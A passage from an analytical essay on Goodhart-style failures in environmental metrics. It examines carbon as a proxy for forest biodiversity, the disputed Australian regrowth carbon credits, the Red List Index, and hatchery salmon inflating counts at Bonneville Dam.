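Ferreira and colleagues worked at a scale closer to the one at which a fund makes choices. In 2010 and 2011 they surveyed 234 sites, each a strip of 10 by 300 metres, in two regions of the Brazilian state of Pará. Thirty were undisturbed forest, 70 were logged, 75 were logged and burnt, and 59 were secondary forest, which had grown back on abandoned farmland. The team recorded 1,537 species of plants, 469 of birds and 156 of dung beetles, and calculated carbon from measurements of the plants. One measure of biodiversity was the number of species at a site, with more weight on those of conservation concern. The other was how closely the site's mix of species resembled that of undisturbed forest.

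Biodiversity rose with carbon up to about 100 tonnes of carbon per hectare, but showed no statistical relation to it above that level. Carbon explained an average of 57% of the variation in the biodiversity measures in secondary forest, 35% in logged and burnt forest, and 6% in forest that was only logged. Undisturbed forest showed no association. The percentages also differed widely between groups of species. In secondary forest, carbon explained 85% of the variation in the number of large-stemmed plant species, which hold much of the carbon themselves, but only 30% for dung beetles.

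The team then simulated a fund with a limited budget. Within each class of forest, an optimisation program chose one set of sites to contain the most carbon and another to contain the most species, again giving more weight to species of conservation concern. If the carbon set covered 60 species and the species set covered 100, the shortfall would be 40%. In the most ecologically valuable forests the shortfall reached 77%, according to *Protecting tropical forest carbon stocks may not prevent large-scale species loss* (2018), a summary by the Stockholm Environment Institute, where one of the researchers works.

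The 77% figure is a worst case. It compares choosing sites by carbon with a program that maximised species using the species list for every site, which no real fund has. A fund that picked sites at random would also fall well short of that program, so the figure doesn't show that carbon is worse than no guide. The figure also comes from choices within one class of forest. Average carbon differed between all four classes, so a fund ranking every site in Pará by carbon would tend to pick undisturbed forest first. This is useful because disturbed forest could regain its number of species but not the same mix.

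The shortfall in the dense forests grew when each tonne cost more to protect there, as it might where the owner would otherwise sell the timber. It shrank when each tonne cost less, as it might where the owner would otherwise clear the land for crops.

When the program could protect a fifth of the undisturbed forest, accepting 1% less carbon let it cover about 8% more species of large-stemmed plants and 10% more small-stemmed ones on average. A later section covers planning programs that look for such trade-offs between carbon and species. But these gains depend on knowing which species live where, and SEI notes that this takes extensive field monitoring.

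### Intact forest on three continents

Ferreira and colleagues had only 30 undisturbed sites, all in one part of the Amazon, and they leave open whether their results apply to all tropical forests. For trees, at least, the lack of a relation in intact forest extends beyond Pará. In *Diversity and carbon storage across the tropical forest biome*, Sullivan, Talbot and colleagues (2017) compiled 360 plots of about one hectare in old-growth lowland forest, 158 in South America, 162 in Africa and 40 in Asia. Carbon and the number of tree species were unrelated within each continent and across all three. The South American and African samples were large enough to reveal even a small effect, but the Asian sample was not, and after adjusting for climate and soil they found a positive relation there.

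Ranking intact forests by carbon can favour those with fewer tree species. The African plots held more carbon per hectare than the South American ones, but even the African plot with the most tree species had fewer than the median plot in South America or Asia.

Carbon in these forests depended mostly on water and, in South America, on soil fertility. Stands with thicker trunks or denser wood also hold more carbon, but neither property had much to do with how many species grew there. This suggests why carbon predicts the number of species only until forests have recovered. Among damaged forests, carbon depends largely on how badly people damaged the place and how long it has had to recover, and the same history determines how many forest species are present. Among recovered forests, that history no longer varies much, so the remaining differences in carbon come mostly from local climate and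 soil.

Results from very small plots are less consistent. Within their one-hectare plots, Sullivan and colleagues found that 0.04-hectare patches with twice as many tree species had about 7% more carbon. A patch with more species is more likely to include one that grows very large, whereas practically every full hectare contains one. *Ecosystem Services and Biodiversity in a Rapidly Transforming Landscape in Northern Borneo* used 98 plots of 0.04 hectares. The number of species rose with carbon in every type of land use except natural forest, where it fell. These small-scale trends are not much help to a fund that buys thousands of hectares of forest. But carbon did distinguish natural forest from rubber gardens and young regrowth. All but one of the natural forest plots were above the median for both carbon and species.

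### A rule with a bend in it

The effect on a fund's choices is easiest to see with invented numbers. Let C be tonnes of carbon per hectare, and count species as a percentage of the average in undisturbed forest:

species = 40 + 0.6 × C, for C up to 100  
species = 100, for C above 100

Suppose a fund has studied only degraded stands with 20 to 90 tonnes of carbon. It finds the first line, which fits those stands perfectly, and applies it everywhere. The line predicts 130 species for a stand of 150 tonnes and 190 for one of 250 tonnes, but both have 100.

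Suppose the 250-tonne stand costs 1.8 times as much to protect as a 100-tonne stand. The rule predicts 1.9 times as many species in the denser stand, so the fund chooses it, but pays 1.8 times as much for the same number of species.

In real stands, species counts would vary around 100 for reasons unrelated to carbon. If the counts follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 15, a fund that protects the most carbon-dense fifth of the stands above 100 tonnes would get an average of 100 species, the same as if it chose at random. A fund that could count the species and pick the richest fifth would get an average of 121.

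This is an extremal failure, since the fund only selects and the rule is accurate throughout the range where the fund tested it. The Amazonian data can't fully settle whether the failure is a change of regime or model insufficiency, because Ferreira and colleagues averaged many possible fits into smooth curves, which would blur a sharp break. A change of regime seems the better description because carbon has different causes on either side of the point where the relationship changes.

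The problem in these plots is milder than in the overcrowded plantations in the first section, where the densest stands held less carbon. Here biodiversity only stops rising as carbon density increases. The evidence for what is lost by using carbon as a guide comes from a simulation with real plots, not from an actual fund that used carbon this way.

### When the satellite flattens too

The carbon figures so far have come from people measuring trees, but a fund would more likely use a satellite map. Once leaves cover the ground completely, extra wood underneath barely changes what an optical sensor records, and short radar waves don't fully reach the trunks. The estimates therefore level off while the actual amount of carbon keeps rising. This effect is called saturation.

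Maps usually show dry biomass, about half of which is carbon. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Temporal Geospatial Foundation Models Improve Global Above-Ground Biomass Estimation* (Sialelli, Scheibenreif and colleagues, 2026) compares machine-learning models with estimates from GEDI, a laser instrument in orbit. The three models examined in detail, including the best one, increasingly underestimated biomass above 200 tonnes per hectare, or roughly 100 tonnes of carbon. Against separate reference data, the best model's estimates were strongly and consistently too low above 300 tonnes. The European Space Agency's widely used biomass map also tended to underestimate dense forest, though there were too few samples at the highest densities to show a clear pattern. The problem is worse because models had little dense forest to learn from, and fewer than 2% of the test samples exceeded 400 tonnes. A scientist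 quoted in *ESA unveils longest-ever dataset on forest biomass*, a notice from Belgium's science policy office (BELSPO), calls densities above 400 tonnes "considerably more difficult" to detect.

Commercial data can have the same weakness. Cao, Sexton and colleagues (2025), in *Validating remotely sensed biomass estimates with forest inventory data*, checked one company's estimates against the US forest inventory in Utah, Nevada and Washington. The two agreed very well over large areas, but the company's values were lower in high-biomass forest. *Integrating national forest inventory, airborne lidar, and satellite imagery for wall-to-wall mapping* (2026), however, describes a satellite model that saturates relatively little in tall canopies and produces many estimates above 1,000 tonnes.

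High readings can also be errors. *Biomazon* (2026), a dataset for the Amazon Basin, includes a comparison with a gridded GEDI map that has scattered pixels above 3,000 tonnes per hectare, far more than anyone has documented in Amazonian forest. This is probably because the map fills gaps with the nearest laser reading, even when that reading is faulty. A fund that bought the land with the highest values on such a map would be choosing it for measurement errors, which is regressional failure.

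Saturation breaks the link between the satellite's signal and the carbon, much like the gauge that reads too low in a strong wind, Manheim and Garrabrant's example of extremal failure. The Amazonian plots show a different break, between the carbon and the species. The two are easy to confuse because both occur near 100 tonnes of carbon. Saturation can't explain what Ferreira and colleagues found, because they measured the plants on the ground. Saturation would also make the line on a graph look steeper at the top, not flat, if species kept rising with carbon, because it compresses the high carbon readings.

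A better instrument would repair only the first link, and it could make the fund's choices worse. If a saturated map shows the 250-tonne stand as 170 tonnes, the fund's rule predicts 142 species, which is 42 too many. With a perfect map, it predicts 190, which is 90 too many. The European Space Agency's Biomass satellite has a radar with a wavelength of about 70 centimetres, long enough to reach trunks and branches. LCLUC, a land-use research programme, gave 26 January 2026 as the date for opening the satellite's data, with refined maps to follow in stages over a five-year mission. The data and maps should improve carbon accounts considerably, but they won't measure the number of species.

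### Restoration at the low-carbon end

This may not matter for most forest restoration, which starts on cleared or badly damaged land, well below 100 tonnes, where carbon is a good guide. Ferreira and colleagues agree that schemes to protect and increase carbon in degraded forests are likely to protect a significant share of the species there, although those forests have fewer species than less disturbed ones.

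How long the objection holds depends on the condition of the land at the start. ESA's *Improved reporting needed on forest carbon emissions* summarises a review of 146 studies of tropical moist forest. After 20 years, forest regrowing on completely cleared land held on average about 38% as much carbon as undisturbed forest, and partly damaged forest held 75%. If undisturbed forest nearby holds 200 tonnes per hectare, those figures are 76 and 150 tonnes. A fund that restores old pasture can therefore use carbon to compare its sites for about two decades. Recovering logged forest may pass 100 tonnes well before then, after which more carbon no longer indicates more species.

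The objection also depends on natural regrowth, because the secondary forests in Pará had regenerated on abandoned farmland. A fund that plants a single fast-growing species raises carbon without bringing back the other species that normally come with it, which is a causal failure. The objection also depends on the land having been forest to begin with. Planting trees in the Cerrado would raise carbon but harm species that need open ground.

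The argument does little to support avoided-deforestation credits, because those projects start on fully forested land, much of it dense forest where carbon density is no longer a guide to where species are.

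## Credits for forest regrowth in dry Australia

Australia issues carbon credits for native forest that grows back on grazing land, mostly in dry country where rain largely decides how many trees survive. The method is officially called human-induced regeneration, and the more than 400 properties enrolled in it cover an area larger than Japan. Big industrial emitters can use the credits to meet their legal limits under the Safeguard Mechanism. According to Head Topics' *Carbon credit study finds phantom forests in Australia's arid outback*, one-third of the credits they use this way come from this method. Government, industry and a group of university researchers have argued since 2022 over whether the forests exist, and whether any regrowth is due to the landholders or the rain.

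### From grazing land to credits

The landholder runs fewer sheep and cattle, controls feral goats or stops clearing young trees, and forest should then grow without planting, from seed and rootstock already in the ground. Only part of the property earns credits. That part must have no forest at the start but must be able to become forest. Australia defines forest as trees at least two metres tall whose canopy covers at least 20% of the ground. The Carbon Market Institute (2021), an industry body, adds that the land must already have some vegetation as evidence that it can become forest.

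Nobody has to measure the carbon either. The landholder multiplies the credited area by a figure for carbon per hectare from a government model. For regrowing forest in an average climate, the model's most recent formula is

B = M × e^(−23.81/a)

where B is the biomass above ground, a is the age of the regrowth in years and M is the most biomass that the site could hold under native vegetation. The formula gives 2% of the maximum after six years, 14% after 12 and 39% after 25. Neither the number of goats removed nor the number of trees on the land appears in it, so the credited carbon rises as the years pass.

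The starting date therefore matters a great deal, and the rules have let projects use a date before they registered. Suppose a project registers in 2016 and earns credits for growth up to 2022. If its regrowth began in 2016, it earns 2% of the maximum. If the regrowth began in 2010, the same six years cover ages six to 12, and the project earns 12%.

As a check on the model, the landholder must show every five years that the canopy on the credited land is increasing against set thresholds. Forest should cover all of that land within about 10 to 15 years of the modelled start.

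### What happened to the tree cover

The best-known critics are a team led by Andrew Macintosh of the Australian National University. Until April 2023, the law barred the Clean Energy Regulator, which runs the scheme, from publishing the location of credited land. After the Regulator released the first maps, the team analysed 182 projects that had registered by the end of 2018, covering 3.4 million hectares of credited land, and published the results in 2024. The team used the government's satellite record from 1988 to 2022, which classifies each 25-metre square of the country as forest, sparse woodland (5% to 19% canopy) or non-woody land.

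The projects had received 27.4 million credits by mid-2022. Between registration and 2022, the share of credited land under forest rose by 3.6 percentage points, but the share under sparse woodland fell by 2.8 points, so the two together gained only 0.8 points, or 28,000 hectares. In 143 of the 182 projects, woody cover fell or barely changed, and those projects received 22.9 million of the credits. Nearly half of the credited land already had sparse woodland or forest at registration, although the model assumes that regrowth starts with little wood.

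The team also looked at 75 projects with credits for at least 13.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare. Land in these regions starts to count as forest at between 13.2 and 20.2 tonnes, so much of the credited land should have been forest by then. Only 21% of it was, and most of that forest was already there when the projects were registered.

To estimate the projects' effect, the researchers compared each one with a three-kilometre-wide belt of land around it, excluding land in other projects. Yearly changes in cover in the belt predicted changes inside the project far better than registration did. Registration added about 0.5% a year to forest cover and had no significant effect on woody cover as a whole. The team concluded that the changes were largely non-additional, but did not estimate how many tonnes were additional.

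That conclusion is slightly too strong for the forest figure. Most projects had been registered for five to seven years, so an effect of half a percentage point a year adds up to 2.5 to 3.5 points, which is most or nearly all of the 3.6-point gain. Yearly changes in forest cover followed those on neighbouring land, but the projects may still have caused much of the small net gain.

The gain was still far too small to justify the credits. If all of the net gain in forest, about 125,000 hectares, had gone from bare ground to 20.2 tonnes per hectare, the total would be 2.5 million tonnes, or 9% of the credits issued. This rough estimate leaves out trees that grew without moving a square into another class.

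### Rain on both sides of the fence

Water limits tree growth in these rangelands, and most of the projects are in areas that get less than 350 millimetres of rain a year. Macintosh's team argues that grazing there has short-lived local effects on young trees but has not generally reduced tree cover over large areas. Trees thickened across much of the grazed eastern rangelands during the twentieth century, particularly after a run of wet years that began in the 1950s. Farmers re-clear more than 300,000 hectares of regrown forest each year, which they would not need to do if livestock kept the trees down. Tree cover on the credited land had also been rising since the late 2000s, before the crediting method existed.

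The causal links at issue are these:

less grazing → more young trees survive → tree cover → carbon in wood  
rainfall → tree cover, inside the project and outside it  
years since the stated start → modelled carbon → credits  
tree cover → five-yearly check → further credits

The method relies on reduced grazing allowing young trees to grow, a link the critics consider weak on land that has never been cleared. Rainfall also affects tree cover, regardless of management. Because rainfall changes over the same period as grazing, a before-and-after comparison can attribute its effect to management. Suppose canopy cover rises from 10% to 16% on a project and from 10% to 15% on the land next door. The five-yearly check records a gain of six points, but management caused only one of them.

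However, rain can't account for most of the missing carbon. It inflates credits when trees grow because of rain rather than the project, but satellite records show that few extra trees grew. Most of the 27.4 million credits were issued because the model adds carbon every year, regardless of rainfall. *A Regulatory Mirage*, a preprint by Macintosh, Evans and colleagues (2024), describes rangelands as "boom-and-bust" ecosystems that are ill-suited to this kind of offset. Drought can also kill trees that grew in wet years, though the credits are for permanent forest.

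### The case for the method

In July 2022 the government appointed a four-person panel under Professor Ian Chubb to review the scheme. *Independent Review of Australian Carbon Credit Units* (Chubb, Bennett and colleagues, 2022) found the method sound. The panel heard evidence on both sides and rejected the argument that a correlation between rainfall and vegetation growth undermines the method. The panel wrote that rainfall is "necessary but not sufficient" for permanent carbon storage, so a project must also deal with whatever kept forest from growing there in the past.

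This argument works where something was suppressing the trees. If a farmer used to bulldoze the regrowth every 15 years, stopping lets the forest return. On land that nobody cleared, poor soil, too little water or competition from existing trees may be limiting growth instead. In that case, removing goats satisfies the rule without producing a forest. The fact that rain alone isn't enough to grow a forest doesn't show that grazing held the trees back.

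The panel seems to have seen this difficulty, because it recommended that before a project receives more credits, the landholder provide evidence that the chosen activity addresses the dominant cause of suppression and that this cause operated throughout the baseline period. The panel did not review individual projects, and it reported before outsiders could see where the credited land was.

The Clean Energy Regulator has defended its administration throughout, telling journalists that claims it was approving projects on uncleared land and over-crediting some of them were "completely false". In May 2023 the climate minister issued a direction on how to run these projects, and the Regulator made every five-yearly check submitted after that subject to an audit. It has since moved to what its *HIR Gateway Audit Requirements* describes as a revised, risk-based approach.

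The Regulator also commissioned regular reviews from Cris Brack, a forest measurement specialist and honorary associate professor at the Australian National University. In the fifth, published by the Clean Energy Regulator (2025), Brack had covered 85 projects, about 30% of those reporting, and found that audits and the Regulator's assessments gave "strong assurance" that landholders were meeting the requirements. According to Head Topics, the Regulator says it has refused areas that could have earned 6.7 million credits. That is substantial compared with the more than 60 million credits that Macintosh says the method has produced.

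These reviews are evidence that landholders follow the rules, but they don't show whether the projects caused the growth. The five-yearly check compares the canopy with a threshold, and a run of wet years can lift the canopy over it. The Clean Energy Regulator (2025) reported in an earlier notice that the projects Brack had reviewed by then had all passed their checks, so his sample could not show how the others were doing. Macintosh, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Brack report on Human Induced Regeneration Gateway Regeneration Checks*, say that the first review gives no basis for refuting their findings, and the team has since complained that Brack did not apply the correct rules when assessing compliance.

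### Can the satellite see young trees?

The strongest scientific reply is the peer-reviewed paper *National-scale datasets systematically underestimate vegetation recovery in Australian carbon farming projects*, by Moore, O'Reilly-Nugent and two colleagues. All four declare that they do paid work for companies that run such projects. They compared the government's satellite record with lidar, a laser scan from aircraft that measures tree height, on 500 plots at five project sites.

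The lidar and satellite classifications agreed on only 56.4% of the plots. Of the 133 plots that lidar classed as sparse woodland, the satellite record classified 22 correctly. Lidar found sparse woodland or forest on more than half of the 270 plots that the satellite record classed as non-woody. Moore and colleagues conclude that the satellite record misses the early regrowth that a successful project would produce.

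The correction for faulty forest-loss maps in the section on avoided deforestation also applies here. The satellite record detected forest on 57% of the plots where lidar found it and wrongly showed forest on 7% of the rest, so it shows about half of any true difference in forest area. Corrected for this, the 3.6-point gain in forest would be about 7 points, and the rough estimate of 9% of credits would become 18%. Young growth is harder to detect. The record shows only about a fifth of new sparse woodland, so the 0.8-point gain in woody cover could be as much as four points. These corrections assume that the error rates at the five sites apply to all 182 projects and every year.

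Even after a generous correction, most of the credited forest is missing. Macintosh's team similarly argues that if the projects were growing as the credits imply, their effects would be obvious across the portfolio despite errors in the data. The correction can't recover growth within a class. A stand that thickens from 6% canopy to 18% is still classed as sparse woodland, and GreenCollar, one of the companies, says that most of the carbon is in wood and roots, which satellite measurements of leaves do not capture.

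The lidar results don't show that any forest grew, either. Moore and colleagues used one survey of each site, from 2021 or 2022. Lidar detected forest on 45% of the plots, but without an earlier survey, nobody can tell whether it grew during the project or was already there.

They also object to the comparison belts, which ranged in size from 4% to 926% of the credited area. Neighbouring land may differ in soil, water, fire history and past management, and some of it may be unable to grow forest or already heavily forested. Moore and colleagues say the direction of the resulting bias cannot be known. Macintosh's team thinks the bias favours the projects, because landholders leave unsuitable ground out of the credited area, so the same growth is a larger percentage inside that area than outside it.

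The objection is sound for a single project. Across the portfolio, however, cover in the belts and inside the projects moved closely together from 1988 until the projects began, which supports using the belts as controls. Evaluators of avoided-deforestation projects use this kind of test for their controls.

Moore and colleagues also point out that few of the observations came from projects more than ten years old, although regrowth is slow at first. The government's formula also assumes a slow start, with the fastest growth at about 12 years. But this argument also counts against the projects, because most of them claimed a starting date well before registration, and their credits assume that they were already past the slow years. Lidar surveys inside and outside project boundaries, repeated several years apart, would answer most of these objections, and the companies already own part of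 the data.

### The dispute in late 2026

In September 2026, the Climate Change Authority's *2026 Review of the Australian Carbon Credit Unit Scheme* described the scheme as "fundamentally sound", with no need for a major redesign. But one of its six recommendations was to examine whether credits from projects that promise to keep their carbon for only 25 years should still count under the Safeguard Mechanism.

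Macintosh and seven others then published *Phantom Forests and the Safeguard Mechanism* in November, according to The Point's *Phantom forests and a carbon price that isn’t* (2026). They examined 50 projects with sharper satellite images and again found little difference between them and the surrounding land. Most of the projects claim about 16 years of regrowth, which weakens the objection that it is too early to judge. The period also included a historically wet run of La Niña years, which tend to bring more rain to eastern Australia.

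*'Invisible forests'*, the new report from the Australian Conservation Foundation, has not been peer reviewed by a journal, and GreenCollar objects that the researchers relied on satellite pictures and a single field visit. The Foundation is a campaign group, and the report calls for a ban on coal and gas companies buying offsets to comply with climate law. The Regulator says it has confidence in the method.

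Registered projects can still earn credits if they pass their checks. The government is preparing a new method, which critics fear will repeat the old one's faults. It is also reviewing the Safeguard Mechanism, as the law requires.

### Clock, baseline or choice of land

The modelled carbon is the clearest causal failure here. Registering a project and naming a start date raises the number of credits year after year, whether or not any trees grow. Part of the failure is also extremal, because the model was used outside the conditions it was built for, on land that already had many trees. Existing trees take water and light from new ones, so the model overstates growth there.

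The effect of rain is mostly a baseline problem. The method assumes that no forest would have grown without the project, but in wet years some would have. As with the old Brazilian baselines, one outside event shifts every project's result at once. The problem becomes a causal failure when governments pay for less grazing in the belief that this grows the trees. Critics estimate that by late 2023 Australia had spent roughly A$300 million on these credits and had contracts for another A$1.2 billion.

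Landholders might also have enrolled land that was about to regrow anyway. The entry rules make this plausible, because they require land that has no forest but shows signs of becoming one. Land that has just lost its canopy to drought meets both conditions, and some of it will recover when the rain returns. This would be a regressional failure, because the rules select places where cover is temporarily low.

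But if this had happened on a large scale, the credited land would have outgrown its neighbours even where the management was useless. It barely outgrew them, and the effect of registration was only about half a point a year, so good management and lucky choice of land together can have contributed roughly that much at most.

It is at least as plausible that landholders chose poor land. Because the model calculates credits from age and area, the most profitable land to enrol may be land where cutting the herd costs little, which tends to be where forest is least likely to grow. Most of the projects are on marginal rangeland, but nobody has published records that would show whether owners chose it for that reason, such as which paddocks they considered and left out. Head Topics notes that the farmers acted under rules that government agencies proposed and administered. A landholder who enrols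 poor country in good faith earns the same credits as one who sees the flaw in the formula.

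## Species indices and animal counts as targets

Some conservation targets count species or animals directly instead of inferring them from carbon or tree canopy. These targets fail when an action raises the number without helping the wild populations it represents. The evidence for this varies. On the Columbia River in the north-western United States, researchers have documented that hatcheries supply more than half of the salmon count, while decades of spending have produced no demonstrable gain in wild fish. Whether hatcheries help or harm the wild runs is contested. For the Red List Index, the main global measure of extinction risk, there are only warnings that this could happen, and for Britain's farmland birds the claim rests on hearsay.

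### From Red List categories to one number

The International Union for Conservation of Nature keeps the Red List, which sorts species by their risk of extinction. Assessors compare a species' population, range and rate of decline with fixed thresholds, then place it in a category from Least Concern to Extinct. The Red List Index condenses the categories of a whole group, such as all birds, into one number. Butchart, Akçakaya and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trends in extinction risk*, give the current formula:

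index = 1 − (sum of the species' weights) / (5 × number of species)

The Red List Index usually gives each species a weight of 0 for Least Concern, 1 for Near Threatened, 2 for Vulnerable, 3 for Endangered, 4 for Critically Endangered and 5 for Extinct. The index is 1 if every species is of Least Concern and 0 if all are extinct. It leaves out species that assessors know too little about to classify.

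A group of ten species might include five of Least Concern, two Near Threatened, and one each Vulnerable, Endangered and Critically Endangered. Their weights add up to 11, so the index is 1 − 11/50, or 0.78. If conservationists improve the Critically Endangered species' status to Endangered, the index rises to 0.80. If a Least Concern species then declines to Near Threatened, the index returns to 0.78.

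Few people would say these two changes cancel out. The developers of the index also tried weights based on the risk of extinction in each category, from 0.0005 for Near Threatened to 0.5 for Critically Endangered. On that scale the rescue counts 900 times as much as the slip. But those weights make the index depend almost entirely on species entering or leaving the Critically Endangered category, so analysts have mostly kept equal steps between categories.

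Species also change category for reasons unrelated to how well they are doing. When the conservation organisation BirdLife International compared its first three assessments of the world's birds, it found that most changes came from better information, revised taxonomy or new criteria. The index therefore includes only changes that assessors judge to be genuine. For the rest, they revise the earlier categories, assuming that the current one had applied all along.

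Suppose a new survey finds that one of the common species in the group of ten is Endangered. If the assessors decide that it has declined, the index falls from 0.78 to 0.72. If they decide that it was always that rare, they also correct the earlier figure, and the index is 0.72 on both dates. The index shows a decline only in the first case, although the species is equally rare in both.

### Newton's warning

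In 2010 governments missed their first global target for slowing biodiversity loss, and the Red List Index was among the measures that showed it. Newton (2011), in *Implications of Goodhart's Law for monitoring global biodiversity loss*, argued that the people designing such indicators had not considered what would happen once the indicators became targets. Newton expected that making the Red List Index a target might change which species conservationists help and how assessors evaluate them, which could undermine the Red List itself.

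The formula could produce the first effect because a species changes the index only when it crosses a threshold, so help raises the index most when a species is just below one of these thresholds. Suppose a species stops being Endangered when it reaches 250 adults. Adding ten adults to a population of 240 moves it up a category, but adding 100 to a population of 60 leaves its category unchanged, although the smaller population was probably in much greater danger.

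Averaging across groups adds a second distortion. The global index is the average of separate indices for mammals, birds, amphibians, reef-building corals and cycads, which are palm-like plants. It covers 11,147 bird species and 340 cycad species, so moving one cycad species to a safer category raises the global figure as much as moving 33 bird species. A manager who wanted to prevent as many extinctions as possible would not value one cycad species at 33 bird species. Anyone who turns extinction risk into a numerical reward for a planning program faces the same problem.

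Newton's second effect is metric manipulation, the more direct kind of causal failure, because an assessor can change the index without affecting any species. The index moves so little that a few judgements could matter. Butchart and colleagues report that conservation reduced the fall in the bird index between 1988 and 2008 from 0.58% to 0.49%, equivalent to keeping 39 species from dropping one category. If assessors wrongly attributed 39 such drops to better information, they would raise the index by as much as the measured effect of conservation. This comparison slightly understates what conservation achieved, because the estimate leaves out species that conservation kept from getting worse.

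The Red List guards against this with detailed guidelines, a committee that handles disputes over assessments, and online forums where outsiders can challenge them. Its categories are broad, so a moderate error in a population estimate often doesn't change a species' category. These safeguards work better against careless assessments than against consistent bias in one direction. Experts still judge what caused each change, and the index's published confidence intervals do not yet include the uncertainty in the assessments themselves.

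*Improvements to the Red List Index* explains that the index's value under an earlier formula depended partly on how often assessors had reassessed the group, so it could be distorted even without any bad judgement. The current formula removed that fault, along with another that let the index rise as species got worse once its value had fallen below zero.

Newton's prediction has had little chance to come true, because few governments have had much at stake in the index. In the 2010s, only six countries included a national version in their reports to the Convention on Biological Diversity. Governments are likely to have more at stake now that the Convention's current plan, the Kunming–Montreal framework, makes the index a headline indicator for its goal of cutting extinction rates and risk tenfold by 2050.

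The new report forms will come with each country's figure already filled in, and governments may replace it with their own. The two figures can differ greatly. The prefilled figure weights each species by the share of its global range that lies within the country, while a national figure usually measures the risk that the species will disappear from that country. A government could raise its national figure by protecting a handful of birds at the edge of a range that covers half a continent. It might have good reasons to, since its citizens may care about losing the bird. But developers of avoided-deforestation projects got generous baselines by choosing between approved methods, and governments will have the same freedom.

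### A sample of plants

Focused conservation can raise a species index. Butchart and colleagues describe a study of 17 vertebrate species that the Durrell Wildlife Conservation Trust, a British charity, had worked to save. The index for these species rose by 67% between 1988 and 2012, whereas the researchers estimated that it would have fallen by 23% without conservation. The improvement was genuine, so this was not a Goodhart failure. The index would mislead only if someone took those 17 species to represent all the others.

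A plant index has to rely on a sample of species. Scientists know of almost 380,000 plant species but have assessed only a small part of them, often those they already thought were in trouble. In 2015, 54% of the plants on the Red List were threatened, but that share reflected which species scientists had chosen to assess more than the state of the world's plants. To avoid this bias, the index in *Green Plants in the Red* uses about 7,000 species: random samples of 1,500 from each of four large groups, plus all 1,028 conifers, cycads and their relatives. Excluding mosses, whose assessments were incomplete, its baseline value was 0.86. About a fifth of the species assessed for the index were threatened.

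The researchers gave three reasons for thinking there was little risk that conservationists would help only the sampled species. The sample is large and covers many groups, regions and habitats. It will also become part of a combined index with tens of thousands of animal species. And 59% of the threatened plants in the sample were listed under a criterion that usually involves a small range and shrinking or worsening habitat, so work that improves their status may also help unsampled plants in the same place.

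Even with nearly 4,000 species assessed, the index can be raised with far less effort than it would take to help plants in general by the same amount. Raising it by 0.01 takes about 200 improvements of one category. If all 380,000 species were in the index, it would take about 19,000, or roughly 95 times as many. Hardly anyone has a reason to raise the index this way, though, because the 200 species would be scattered over many countries and no single government would gain much from a slightly better global figure.

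The argument from shared habitat is better because it concerns how the help works. Stopping the clearing of a forest to save one sampled orchid also saves the plants around it, but fencing off the orchid's last 50 plants, or raising seedlings in a greenhouse and planting them out, helps only that species. The index doesn't show which method was used. Assessing a new random sample of plant species later would reveal the difference, since those species would show no improvement if only the original ones had been helped.

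How the groups are weighted also affects the index, even if everybody acts in good faith. Conifers, cycads and their relatives make up about 0.3% of known plant species but a quarter of the index, and 40% of their species are threatened, the highest share of any group. Weighting the groups by their numbers of species raised the index from 0.86 to 0.91.

### Feeding the indicator birds

A national indicator based on a few bird species would be much easier to influence than a sample of thousands of plants. Indices based on animal counts respond sooner than the Red List Index, which changes only when a species crosses a threshold. Butchart and colleagues note that such indices need detailed data, which often exist only for a small and possibly biased set of species.

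Britain uses a group of birds to indicate the health of its farmed countryside. A contributor to an online naturalists' forum, in a thread called *Goodhart's Law in the environment*, says this gave the government an incentive to help those birds in particular, for example by having seed put out in winter, so that it could claim its policies were working. The contributor says most of the birds kept declining anyway, but gives no figures and no source for the government's motive.

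If the account is right, the index kept falling, so the measures didn't produce a false success, but they could have made the loss of farmland wildlife look smaller than it was. Winter seed feeds birds that eat grain, but does nothing for the insects and wild flowers that disappear from intensively farmed land. The indicator birds might then have declined more slowly than the rest of the wildlife on the same farms. Testing this would require counting the listed birds, similar unlisted birds and insects on farms with and without the seed. Seed might also help unlisted birds, much as saving a forest for one orchid helps the species around it. Without such a comparison, the farmland birds only illustrate how an indicator could fail.

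The writer also recalls a worse case, in which people removed other fish from North American streams because stream health was judged by salmon numbers. But the writer isn't sure which country this happened in, and the story may be exaggerated.

Evidence was already lacking more widely when Newton wrote. *The why, what, and how of global biodiversity indicators* (Jones, Collen and colleagues, 2011) reviewed four leading indicators, including the Red List Index, and called for a better understanding of how they respond to policy.

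### Counting salmon at Bonneville Dam

The best evidence comes from the Columbia River, where people have counted salmon at Bonneville Dam for decades. Salmon hatch in fresh water, spend one to four years at sea, and return to spawn. Between 5 and 16 million a year once migrated past the dam's site. Overfishing, dams and damage to streams had cut the run to fewer than a million by the 1970s and 1980s.

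Two policies aim to bring the fish back, but their goals differ. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council, which plans for energy and wildlife in the region, has a goal of 5 million salmon and steelhead (a sea-going trout) returning to the basin, wherever they hatched, and had hoped to reach it by 2025. Returns at Bonneville averaged less than 1.5 million in the 2010s, and in June 2026 the Council kept the goal in its new programme, according to the Council's *Council approves 2026 Columbia River Basin Fish and Wildlife Program* (2026). The Endangered Species Act, under which the federal government listed 12 of the basin's runs as threatened or endangered in the 1990s, aims to restore wild fish that spawn naturally.

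The count at Bonneville separates fish by species but doesn't distinguish wild fish from hatchery fish. Hatcheries in the basin release about 140 million young salmon and steelhead a year. *Return(s) on investment* (Jaeger and Scheuerell, 2023) estimated how many of the returning adults came from these releases. For each species, the number of young fish released above the dam was multiplied by the share that tagging studies had found to survive and return, which averaged 1.2%. By this estimate, an average of 782,000 hatchery fish and 571,000 others returned each year from 2000 to 2016, so hatcheries supplied about 58% of the count.

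Bonneville is about 3.6 million fish short of the Council's 5 million. At 1.2% survival, hatcheries alone could fill the gap by releasing another 300 million young fish a year, without adding any wild fish. But crowding in the river and the sea would lower survival long before releases reached that level, so a manager who relied on the 1.2% would run into an extremal failure as well.

### Nine billion dollars and the wild runs

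Over four decades, federal and state agencies have spent more than $9 billion, in 2020 dollars, to restore the basin's salmon and steelhead. Jaeger and Scheuerell asked whether this had produced more wild fish. They could not simply compare spending with the number of wild fish, because the dam count doesn't show that number, part of the money went to hatcheries, and measures such as predator control help both wild and hatchery fish.

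They approached the question from two sides. First they built a statistical model of the yearly returns of Chinook, coho, sockeye and steelhead from 1970 to 2020. It related the returns to spending two to four years earlier, hatchery releases, conditions in the ocean, the flow of the river, and the number of adults that had returned a generation before. This gave the number of returning fish, wild and hatchery together, that spending and releases could account for. Then they subtracted their separate estimate of hatchery fish:

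extra wild fish = returns that the model attributes to spending and releases − hatchery returns estimated from survival

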